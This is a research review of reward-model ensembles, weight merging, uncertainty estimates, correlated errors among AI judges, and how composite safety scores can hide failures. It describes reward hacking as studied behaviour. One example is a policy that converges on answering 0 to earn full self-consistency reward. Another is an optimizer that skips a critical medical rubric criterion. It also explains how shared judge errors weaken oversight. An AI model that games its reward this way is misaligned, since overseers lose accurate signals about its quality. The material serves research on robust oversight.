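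The averaging rule was already fairly cautious, because it averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, and one very low probability pulls that average down sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to using a probability of 0.31. The collapse therefore suggests that such low probabilities had become rare, although the researchers didn't test the minimum or a variance penalty. Their evaluators were also general language models answering a question, not reward models trained on preferences.

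One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which kept changing during training. The danger is greater when every vote comes from the policy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that earned a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same problem. After 846 training steps, it correctly solved a chemistry problem and a physics problem but then gave 0 as the final answer to both. It received a perfect reward because all its attempts had the same final answer, 0.

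A small amount of outside information did largely prevent the collapse in the four-evaluator study. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the evaluator had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when it had answers for only 1%.

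## Can the benefit of an ensemble be had at the cost of one model?

An ensemble of k reward models needs about k times as much computing time and memory as one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured the time for models with 1.1 billion parameters. One reward model took about an hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 answers, while four took about four hours to train and 1,544 milliseconds to score a batch. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters fills 14 gigabytes of memory, and five fill 70.

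The members of an ensemble are trained only once, but every member must score every answer. Best-of-n with 12,500 candidates and five reward models takes 62,500 scores per prompt. Reinforcement learning also has to keep the policy in memory alongside the reward models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, report that they couldn't run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models for this reason. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that need less compute and memory, either by merging the members into one model or by letting them share most of their parameters.

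### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model, then averages each weight (a number that training adjusts) across them to make a single model. Scoring with this model takes no more compute than scoring with any one of the originals. Each original still needs its own training run, though a developer who tries several learning rates anyway will already have those runs.

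Averaging the weights of networks trained from scratch produces nonsense. A neural network is not a linear function of its weights, and two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. But models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough together that models on the straight line between them also work well. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. In Ramé and colleagues' version, if one reward model has an accuracy of 75% and another 77%, the model halfway between them should reach at least 76%. *Rewarded soups* (2023) found the same property in policies trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards.

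A short calculation shows why averaging weights resembles averaging scores. Write each member's weights as φ̄ + δᵢ, where φ̄ is the average and the deviations δᵢ sum to zero. For small deviations, member i's score is approximately

r(φ̄) + g · δᵢ,

where g is the gradient of the score at φ̄. Averaging over the members removes the second term and leaves r(φ̄), the merged model's score. The two methods differ only in terms of order δ² and higher.

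Ramé and colleagues tested this on 92,000 comparisons of summaries that came from different models than the training summaries. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy and both beat the individual members, though all accuracies lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%. The gain was larger when the members differed more, for instance in learning rate or starting checkpoint. Averaging checkpoints from a single training run, which would also have avoided training several models, helped less.

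### Why merging can discard label noise

The small differences between the two methods matter when the labels are noisy. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared merging two models with averaging their scores. The merged model reproduced far fewer of the swapped labels, so it had memorized less of the noise. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training examples but more accurate on summaries from new sources.

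They explain this with a simplified two-layer model. In each training run, the first layer either picks up a feature of the text or misses it, and the second layer uses only the features that the first layer picked up. Let p be the share of runs that learn a feature. Averaging the models' scores multiplies the feature's contribution by p, because the feature contributes fully in a share p of the runs. Averaging the models' weights scales both layers by p, which multiplies the contribution by p².

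Suppose one run in five memorizes a quirk of some mislabelled examples. The quirk has a weight of 0.2 when the scores are averaged and 0.04 in the merged model. A bias toward long answers that all five runs learn keeps its full weight of 1 under both methods. Merging may even strengthen such a bias relative to real signs of quality. If only three of the five runs learn one of these signs, its weight is 0.6 with averaging and 0.36 with merging, so length counts 1.7 times as much as that sign with averaging and 2.8 times as much with merging. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the merged model probably will too.

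Merging also loses information that an ensemble provides, because a single model gives only one score, with no disagreement to penalize and no minimum to take. Ramé and colleagues reply that a simple mean often does about as well as the more cautious rules, citing Eisenstein and colleagues. That holds for human preferences, but Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules beat the mean when 25% of labels were flipped. Merging may partly make up for the loss in that case, since it removes some of the noise in a different way.

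### How well merged reward models resist optimization

Ramé and colleagues trained small reward models on summary comparisons labelled by PaLM-L, a large Google language model, and used the same labeller to judge the results. In best-of-n with up to 1,000 candidates, the summaries chosen by merged models beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. A merge of six models won more often than it lost against every other selection method they tried.

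One policy was trained by reinforcement learning against the six-model merge and another against the best single reward model. The first policy won 79.4% of comparisons with the second, and 99.8% with the original model. Merging didn't prevent overoptimization. Quality, as scored by a larger reward model, eventually fell in every case, but it fell later when the merge had more members. A merge of ten delayed the fall further than a merge of six but reached no higher peak, perhaps because the four added models were less accurate.

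The 79.4% comes from comparing six merged models with one, so it doesn't show that merging beats an ordinary ensemble. For that comparison, Ramé and colleagues could run an ensemble of only two models. A policy trained on the average of the two models' scores began to overoptimize early and ended up clearly worse than one trained on a merge of two. This is surprising given how similar the two methods' accuracies were. The result is some evidence for merging, but it comes from one task and one size of reward model. Using the labeller as the judge also favours every method in the study, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

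### Several heads or adapters on one backbone

Another approach keeps separate scores but shares most of the network. In a reward model, a large transformer (the backbone) turns an answer into a list of numbers, and a small linear layer (the head) turns those numbers into a score. An ensemble can use one backbone with several heads. It can also give each member a LoRA adapter, which leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter has only 65,536.

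Zhang and colleagues give the parameter counts using M for the backbone, L for a head and A for an adapter. The third column below is an illustration with five members, a backbone of 7 billion parameters, heads of 4,096 parameters and adapters of about 4 million.

| Ensemble | Parameters | Example | Passes through the backbone per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | 35 billion | 5 |
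| Several heads | M + kL | 7.00 billion | 1 |
| Several adapters | M + kL + kA | 7.02 billion | 5 |
| Merged weights | M + L | 7.00 billion | 1 |

Adapters save memory but little scoring time, because each one changes the calculations inside the backbone. Heads save both memory and time, but they can differ only in how they weigh the same features. If the backbone represents a good answer and a bad one identically, each head scores them equally, so no way of combining the heads' scores can distinguish the two answers.

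Zhang and colleagues compared three-member ensembles that used separate models, adapters or heads alone. They tested each kind on best-of-n with up to 200 candidates and on PPO, with GPT-4 judging the answers. All the ensembles did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n, separate models and adapters did better than heads alone. In PPO, adapters did best. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, the policies scored 4.35 with adapters, 4.20 with heads and 4.16 with separate models, each with an uncertainty of 0.10 to 0.14.

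Those gaps are too small to rank the methods. The source of the last figure is also unclear, because the paper describes these as PPO results but says elsewhere that PPO with separate models was impossible to run. The training schedules differed too. Adapters alone performed poorly, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole backbone on a noisier preference dataset and then trained the adapters on human preferences. The other ensembles learned from both datasets without this split into stages, and training last on the human data may explain some of the adapters' advantage.

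Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues got better results from heads alone in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024). They used three heads on a backbone of 1.3 billion parameters and took the minimum score. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during PPO. With three heads, it held up better and reached a level similar to that of three separate reward models. The shared model also needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model. The two groups used different aggregation rules, models and judges, so it's hard to say why heads did better in one study than in the other.

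### Merging experts that trained together

Fu and Xue combine sharing and merging. They make eight copies of each feed-forward layer (the part that processes each token separately) in a fine-tuned language model. One copy, the shared expert, is always active and has a weight of 0.75. For each token, a router picks two, four or six of the other seven and divides the remaining 0.25 among them. After training the model on preferences, they average the eight copies back into one layer, keeping the shared expert's weight at 0.75 and fitting the other seven weights on 1,000 preference pairs.

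The result, UMM-RM, took about two hours to train, half the time needed for four separate reward models. It scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as a single model. In PPO, versions trained with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than a four-model ensemble or a three-model WARM merge. UMM-RM's gold score still declined after its peak but stayed well above the single model's.

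GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the resulting policies' answers. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons with a policy trained on the four-model mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. Against a policy trained on the minimum, it won 28.3% and lost 11.5%. The four-expert version did worse than the policy trained on the mean, winning 11.8% and losing 17.1%. Even the six-expert version beat the model from before reinforcement learning by only 36.4% to 29.3%, so its advantage over other reward models partly reflects how little any of them improved the policy.

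Accuracy on held-out preferences is weaker evidence. On one helpfulness dataset, UMM-RM reached 57.6%, the four-model mean 55.0% and the single reward model 44.6%, which is worse than guessing. With 500 test pairs, the sampling error on each figure is about 2.2 points, so UMM-RM's lead over the ensemble could be due to chance.

The method also depends on the shared expert's weight. At 0.1, the policy showed clear reward hacking. At 0.75, the gold score reached the highest peak and then declined, while 0.5 gave the best score at the end. A developer without a gold evaluator would have trouble choosing between these weights. Merging also had a drawback, since the six-expert model's gold score generally kept rising through training when Fu and Xue left the experts unmerged. Scoring with unmerged experts took 2.4 times as long, however.

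### Estimating uncertainty with one reward model

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, do this by asking which other weights would have fitted the training data nearly as well. They train one reward model with a LoRA adapter and approximate the plausible adapter weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained ones. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit and wide where it would hardly matter. This is the Laplace approximation. The variance of an answer's score is then

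gᵀΣg,

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and g is the gradient of the score with respect to them. An answer whose score depends on weights that the data barely constrain gets a high variance, and the method subtracts a multiple of the variance or of its square root.

Yang and colleagues tested this in the same kind of simulated set-up as Coste and colleagues, with 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. The reward model had only 70 million parameters. Its gold score started to fall at large numbers of candidates, and subtracting the uncertainty made the fall considerably smaller. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single reward model. Yang and colleagues tested the method only with best-of-n, not with reinforcement learning, where a policy could search for answers that are wrong but look certain.

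A simpler version, which *RewardUQ* (2026) includes in its comparison of methods, applies the idea only to the head. If z is the backbone's description of an answer, the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the training pairs.

Here z⁺ describes the preferred answer in a pair, z⁻ describes the rejected one, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose λ = 1 and there are two features, length and an odd format. The answers within training pairs differ so much in length that the length entry in H is 10,000, but they never differ in format, so the format entry is 1. An answer with a format value of 10 then has an uncertainty of 10, and a penalty will keep the optimizer away from it, while an answer with a length value of 10 has an uncertainty of only 0.1.

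Now suppose the labels consistently favour length, and the head has learned to add one undeserved point per unit of length. The long answer gets 10 undeserved points, with very little uncertainty. Four times as many comparisons from the same annotators would halve the uncertainty to 0.05 but leave the 10 points in place, because a Bayesian reward model's uncertainty reflects a lack of data and not bias in the data.

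Yang and colleagues also combine the method with an ensemble and divide the average variance by the number of members. This assumes the members' errors are independent, so the penalty is too small when members share errors.

### Which uncertainty estimate works best?

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate uncertainty: several small neural-network heads, several LoRA adapters, the Bayesian linear head and random dropout. Dropout scores the same answer repeatedly, each time with some of the model's internal values switched off at random, and measures how much the score varies. The researchers trained each kind on three preference datasets and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. The backbones ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout, which need more computing.

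Each method gives an answer a range of plausible scores. A model counts as confident about a comparison if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. With T comparisons right and F wrong, of which CT and CF are confident, the ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

For example, a model might get 80 of 100 comparisons right and be confident about 40 of those. It scores 0.42 if it is also confident about 2 of its 20 mistakes, and 0.20 if it is confident about 10 of them.

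The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the neural-network heads on one dataset. The size of the backbone and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Heads on a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. On a general-purpose backbone, adapters and dropout did better than these heads because they could change the features as well as the final score. Larger backbones brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

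The researchers tested the methods on ordinary benchmark answers and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the ranking doesn't show which method would best withstand optimization. Starting every head from the same preference-trained backbone may improve the benchmark score but give the whole ensemble that backbone's biases.

### Do cheap ensembles share too many errors?

The usual objection to all these methods is that members built on one pretrained model share its errors. Weight averaging requires a shared pretrained model, because linear mode connectivity fails without one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining runs make an ensemble more robust than different fine-tuning runs do, but weight averaging can't combine models from different pretraining runs. The objection also applies to adapters. Yang and colleagues cite work that found the members of plain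 LoRA ensembles too similar, and they added a training term to make the members more diverse.

Ahmed and colleagues' result doesn't settle the objection. Three heads did about as well as three separate models, but those models all started from one pretrained model. The result could mean that heads preserve an ensemble's diversity, or that this ensemble had little diversity to lose. Ramé and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Fu and Xue also compared their methods only with ensembles that shared a pretrained start. None of these studies tested its method against separately pretrained reward models, which would show how much of an ensemble's benefit the method loses.

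The gold evaluators may also have missed errors they shared with the reward models. Ahmed and colleagues used a larger model from the same family as the reward models, and Fu and Xue used one trained on the same preference data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the gold evaluator supplied the training labels.

The objection is weaker for errors that vary between training runs. The swapped-label experiment shows that models with the same pretraining memorize different noise, and that merging them removes part of it. If a developer's main problem is noisy or scarce labels, a merged model or a few heads may provide much of the benefit of a full ensemble. If the main worry is a bias in the pretrained model, the money is probably better spent on a second reward model of different origin. A developer could also merge several fine-tuning runs within each of two model families, then take the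 mean or minimum of the two merged models' scores. This would double the compute needed for scoring but restore some of the disagreement that merging removes. A bias in the preference data would still remain if both families learned from the same annotators.

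## How independent are different AI judges and safety benchmarks?

Reward models with the same pretraining or the same preference data tend to share errors. A developer could try to avoid this by using language models from several companies as judges. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, with a panel of three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

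On three sets of factual questions, the judges saw a reference answer and decided whether a system's answer contained it. Verga and colleagues measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, while GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel's rankings also correlated more closely than GPT-4's (0.92 against 0.82) with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much to run.

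GPT-4 also favoured its own family, ranking another version of GPT-4 second when people had ranked it fourth. In a panel, only one judge in three would have this bias. But part of GPT-4's poor result came from its prompt. When Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to "overthink", its kappa on the first set of questions rose from 0.63 to 0.73, about the same as GPT-3.5's but still below the panel's.

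### The jury theorem

The hope that many judges will outperform one goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with 25.

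Voters are independent in this sense if one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. Nine copies of the same judge all make the same mistakes, so their majority vote is still right only 70% of the time, like a single copy.

Judges can also lack independence because they find the same questions hard. For example, judges might be right 85% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 10% of the time on the fifth, which contains a trap. Each judge would be right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of nine such judges would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong, scoring about 80%. Adding more judges can't raise the score above 80%, because it makes the majority even more likely to get the trap questions wrong.

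### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested how independent nine AI judges were of one another. The judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority choice as correct.

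Kohli found that the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated a panel of independent judges, using each real judge's error rates on easy, medium and hard items, and that panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

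The judges voted unanimously on 319 items and were still wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous votes.

The results were similar on two more inference datasets and a set of preference comparisons. The effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5, and the best judge beat the panel each time. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

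Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. The pair with the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93.

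Better ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem either. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points, even though the weights were calculated using the correct labels. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered the score on the main dataset but closed 10.5% of the gap to independence on another dataset. No stable method closed more than 11%. Weights based on the judges' error correlations closed 20.6% on the preference comparisons but did worse than a simple majority vote on one of the inference datasets.

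Some of these shared errors could be reasonable differences of interpretation, since people often disagreed about the sentence pairs. The judges also labeled too many pairs as contradictions, which accounted for about half of the wrong labels on the items that all nine missed. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. For ten human annotators, Kohli estimated an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

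### Better than most judges, worse than the best

The two studies compared panels with different single judges, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether panels help. Verga and colleagues compared their panel mainly with GPT-4, which was not the best judge for their task, while Kohli compared the nine-judge panel with its best member.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A majority vote scored 84.3%, about 10 points above the average model and better than all but the top four. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote still got some of these wrong because weaker models had equal votes and often made the same mistakes. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same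 wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The choice of comparison doesn't fully explain the earlier disagreement, because Verga and colleagues' panel also narrowly beat its own best member on two of the three question sets (0.763 against 0.749 and 0.906 against 0.902). On the third, Claude 3 Haiku alone did slightly better. The judges also had a reference answer to check against, so they relied less on knowledge and opinions they might share.

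Identifying the best judge requires reliable labels, and the best judge may differ between tasks. A developer without labels can use a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge, but for a developer who has them, testing each judge and using the best one may work just as well and cost less.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem across far more models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

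More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. On the smaller leaderboard, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer mattered more than accuracy. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

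Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is how often two models choose the same option, and chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. The measure corrects for chance agreement so that two models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. For example, two independent models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options agree 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

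A faulty answer key could produce some of this pattern, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Some of the errors Manrique and colleagues found may have a similar cause. All 15 models missed the same five legal questions, and the researchers attribute three of those failures to a missing document, an ambiguous question or a disputed legal doctrine.

Similarity also affects how models grade one another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The partial correlations between similarity and score, controlling for accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice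 versions of the questions.

A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark that mistake as correct. This is a problem for optimization because the policy, like the judges, is a language model. If the policy and every judge on the panel make the same factual error, training will reward the policy for that error.

### Judges with a different design

One possible remedy is to add a judge that works differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give each verdict a probability without writing any text. It also tested three ordinary judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are inexpensive models that reason before answering. All five graded chatbot replies, essays and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers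 compared their verdicts with human ratings.

The researchers then looked at the 84 errors that the first decision model, Jev, made most confidently. The three ordinary judges gave 252 verdicts on the same items, and 96.0% of them repeated Jev's error. The researchers estimated that 50.3% would have done so if the errors were independent, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong verdict on comparable items. For the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive versions of the ordinary judges also repeated most of these errors. The median verdict of a group of judges was never significantly better than the verdict of its most accurate member.

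Human disagreement may explain part of the overlap. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on ones the raters had disagreed about. The judges may also have learned from one another. The Decider's published training code uses a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of its training examples. Rao and Callison-Burch can't separate these explanations, but the overlap shows that judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes.

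### How often do all the judges fail together?

The correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often an entire panel is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a standard probability result to show this for any group of three or more models.

The table gives three possible error patterns for a panel of three judges over 1,000 answers. In every column, each judge is wrong on 100 answers and each pair is wrong together on 10, as expected if their errors were independent. The pairwise correlations are therefore zero, and the effective number of judges is 3.

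| Judges that are wrong | Never all three | Fully independent | Alone or all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 729 | 720 |
| One | 240 | 243 | 270 |
| Two | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A majority vote makes the fewest errors in the last column, 10 compared with 28 or 30 in the others. But a cautious rule such as the minimum does worst there. It overrates an answer only if every judge does, which happens for 10 answers in the last column and at most one in the others. A search through 1,000 answers could find those 10. Developers using a cautious rule therefore need to count directly how many answers every judge overrates.

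The all-wrong rate also limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, including voting. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no such method can be right on more than 95%.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a common method for estimating joint failures from pairs of models. Each model has a hidden score drawn from a normal distribution and makes an error when that score falls below a threshold. The correlations between scores determine how often two models fail together. Chen fitted this kind of estimate to 67 models answering 330 competition maths problems. Depending on the version, it predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.1% to 2.3% of the problems, but they did so on 5.2%. The underestimate grew with the number of models, and Chen attributes it to shared failures that pairwise correlations can't represent.

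The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen gives a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 for the ratio of the observed rate to the simpler prediction. The models were also solving problems rather than judging answers, and some may have missed a problem because it was hard rather than because they shared a misconception.

Question format also affects how often models fail together. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when the answers were multiple-choice. When Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions that every model missed. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is almost certain to guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together on open-ended tasks. However, five AI judges graded the free-text answers, and they could have made shared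 errors.

All these studies measure how much the models' errors overlap before anyone optimizes against the models. The overlap will probably be larger on optimized answers, as it was when Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy against four evaluators from different developers.

### Do safety benchmarks measure different things?

A developer can also combine benchmarks that are meant to measure different aspects of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning. If they do, a model can score better on all of them just by becoming more capable.

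They first collected scores from 26 chat models on capability benchmarks, including tests of maths and common sense. They then calculated the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

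Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues classed MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as alignment benchmarks because they measure how well a model satisfies human preferences. Their correlation with capability isn't surprising, since people tend to prefer more capable assistants.

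Two benchmarks with different names provide overlapping evidence if both track capability. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with capability and they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be about 0.64. Good results on both could then reflect a single improvement in capability.

A benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't prove that the benchmark is good or bad. A high correlation may arise because more capable models are safer in some ways, for instance because they misunderstand fewer instructions. A low correlation could mean that the scores are random, since random scores would have no correlation with anything. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would be distinct from capability, so they recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation.

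These figures come from models available in 2024, from very small ones to some of the largest open models of the time. Such a wide range tends to raise correlations, so the benchmarks might correlate less among leading models of similar capability.

The legal study by Manrique and colleagues is a more recent comparison of several measures, though not of safety benchmarks. Multiple-choice accuracy and the correctness of free-text answers ranked the 15 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, but the free-text scores showed a weakness that the multiple-choice scores did not. The best model scored 0.905 out of 1 on multiple-choice accuracy, while no model scored above 0.451 on free-text correctness. Models that scored higher on a third measure, how directly an answer addressed the question, tended to score lower on correctness (a correlation of −0.46).

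## Can a composite safety score hide a serious failure?

Averaging the Colombian law study's scores for directness and correctness would let a model make up for wrong answers by being direct. Such an average is compensatory, because a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. A non-compensatory score stays low if any one component is bad enough.

Suppose a developer scores two AI systems from 0 to 1 on helpfulness, honesty and refusing dangerous requests.

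| Rule | System A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | System B: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. The arithmetic mean ranks A first, even though A refuses only a tenth of the dangerous requests. The other two rules rank B first. When several evaluators score the same quality, taking the minimum guards against one evaluator's mistake. Here the components measure different qualities, so A's refusal score of 0.1 may be accurate.

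Anyone who sees A's three scores side by side will notice the problem. Training and automatic selection use only the combined score, so the formula for combining scores matters more in training and selection than in a published table.

### What the weights mean

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, explains that the weights in a mean determine how much a gain on one component offsets a loss on another. That is all they do in a mean, although people usually choose them to express importance. With weights of 3 and 1, a gain of three points on the second component offsets a loss of one point on the first, whether the first component's score is excellent or terrible.

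Equal weights also determine how much a gain on one component can offset a loss on another. If two components measure nearly the same thing, that thing counts double, and a category with more components counts for more. In an index with ten tests of helpfulness and two of deception, equal weights give deception one sixth of the total weight.

With a geometric mean, the gain needed on one component to offset a small loss on another depends on their scores. System A scores 0.9 on honesty and 0.1 on dangerous requests, so offsetting a small loss on dangerous requests takes a gain about nine times as large on honesty. For system B, an equal gain is enough. A geometric mean gives less protection against hidden failures as the number of components grows. A system with nine perfect scores and one score of 0.1 has a geometric mean of 0.79, which looks respectable.

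The arithmetic and geometric means are both power means. A power mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as p goes to minus infinity. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that a power mean is still an arithmetic mean of transformed scores, so high scores can still offset low ones. With the geometric mean, for example, doubling one score makes up for halving another.

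### The Human Development Index

The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, which *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010) had also proposed. *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index* (Zambrano, 2011) notes that the new formula, unlike the old one, penalizes uneven results.

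In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra yearly income per person would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in a country's index score. The amount was 51 cents in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income score was so low that a few cents raised it by a large percentage, and the index uses a geometric mean, which depends on percentage changes. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in the index for all but eight of 169 countries.

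The index's makers defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a post published by New York University's Development Research Institute. They wanted a country to gain most from improving what it has least of, but the scarcest component isn't always the most important.

The same thing could happen with an AI system. Suppose a change in training lowers a system's safety score from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises its helpfulness score from 0.1 to 0.17. The geometric mean rises from 0.28 to 0.29, while the arithmetic mean falls from 0.45 to 0.34. A developer who chose the geometric mean to keep gains on one metric from offsetting losses on another would therefore accept a large loss of safety, even though the arithmetic mean fell.

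The OECD considers both arithmetic and geometric means unsuitable when a gain in one component should not make up for a loss in another. It suggests comparing options on each component separately and using only their rank order. In training, a simpler choice is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails a requirement.

### How an optimizer uses compensation

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a good answer. Where no answer key exists, researchers increasingly train language models by rewarding them for the weighted share of criteria an answer meets. Suppose a medical rubric has one critical criterion with weight 3, recognizing an emergency, and four easy ones with weight 1, such as a reminder to drink water. The model can always meet all four easy criteria if it doesn't try to recognize the emergency. When it does try, it succeeds 40% of the time and has room for only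 two easy ones.

| Strategy | Average score, weighted sum | Average score, zero if the critical criterion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the critical criterion | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0 |
| Attempt it | (0.4 × 3 + 2)/7 = 0.46 | 0.4 × 5/7 = 0.29 |

Training on the weighted sum therefore favours a model that never looks for the emergency. The gate reverses the order.

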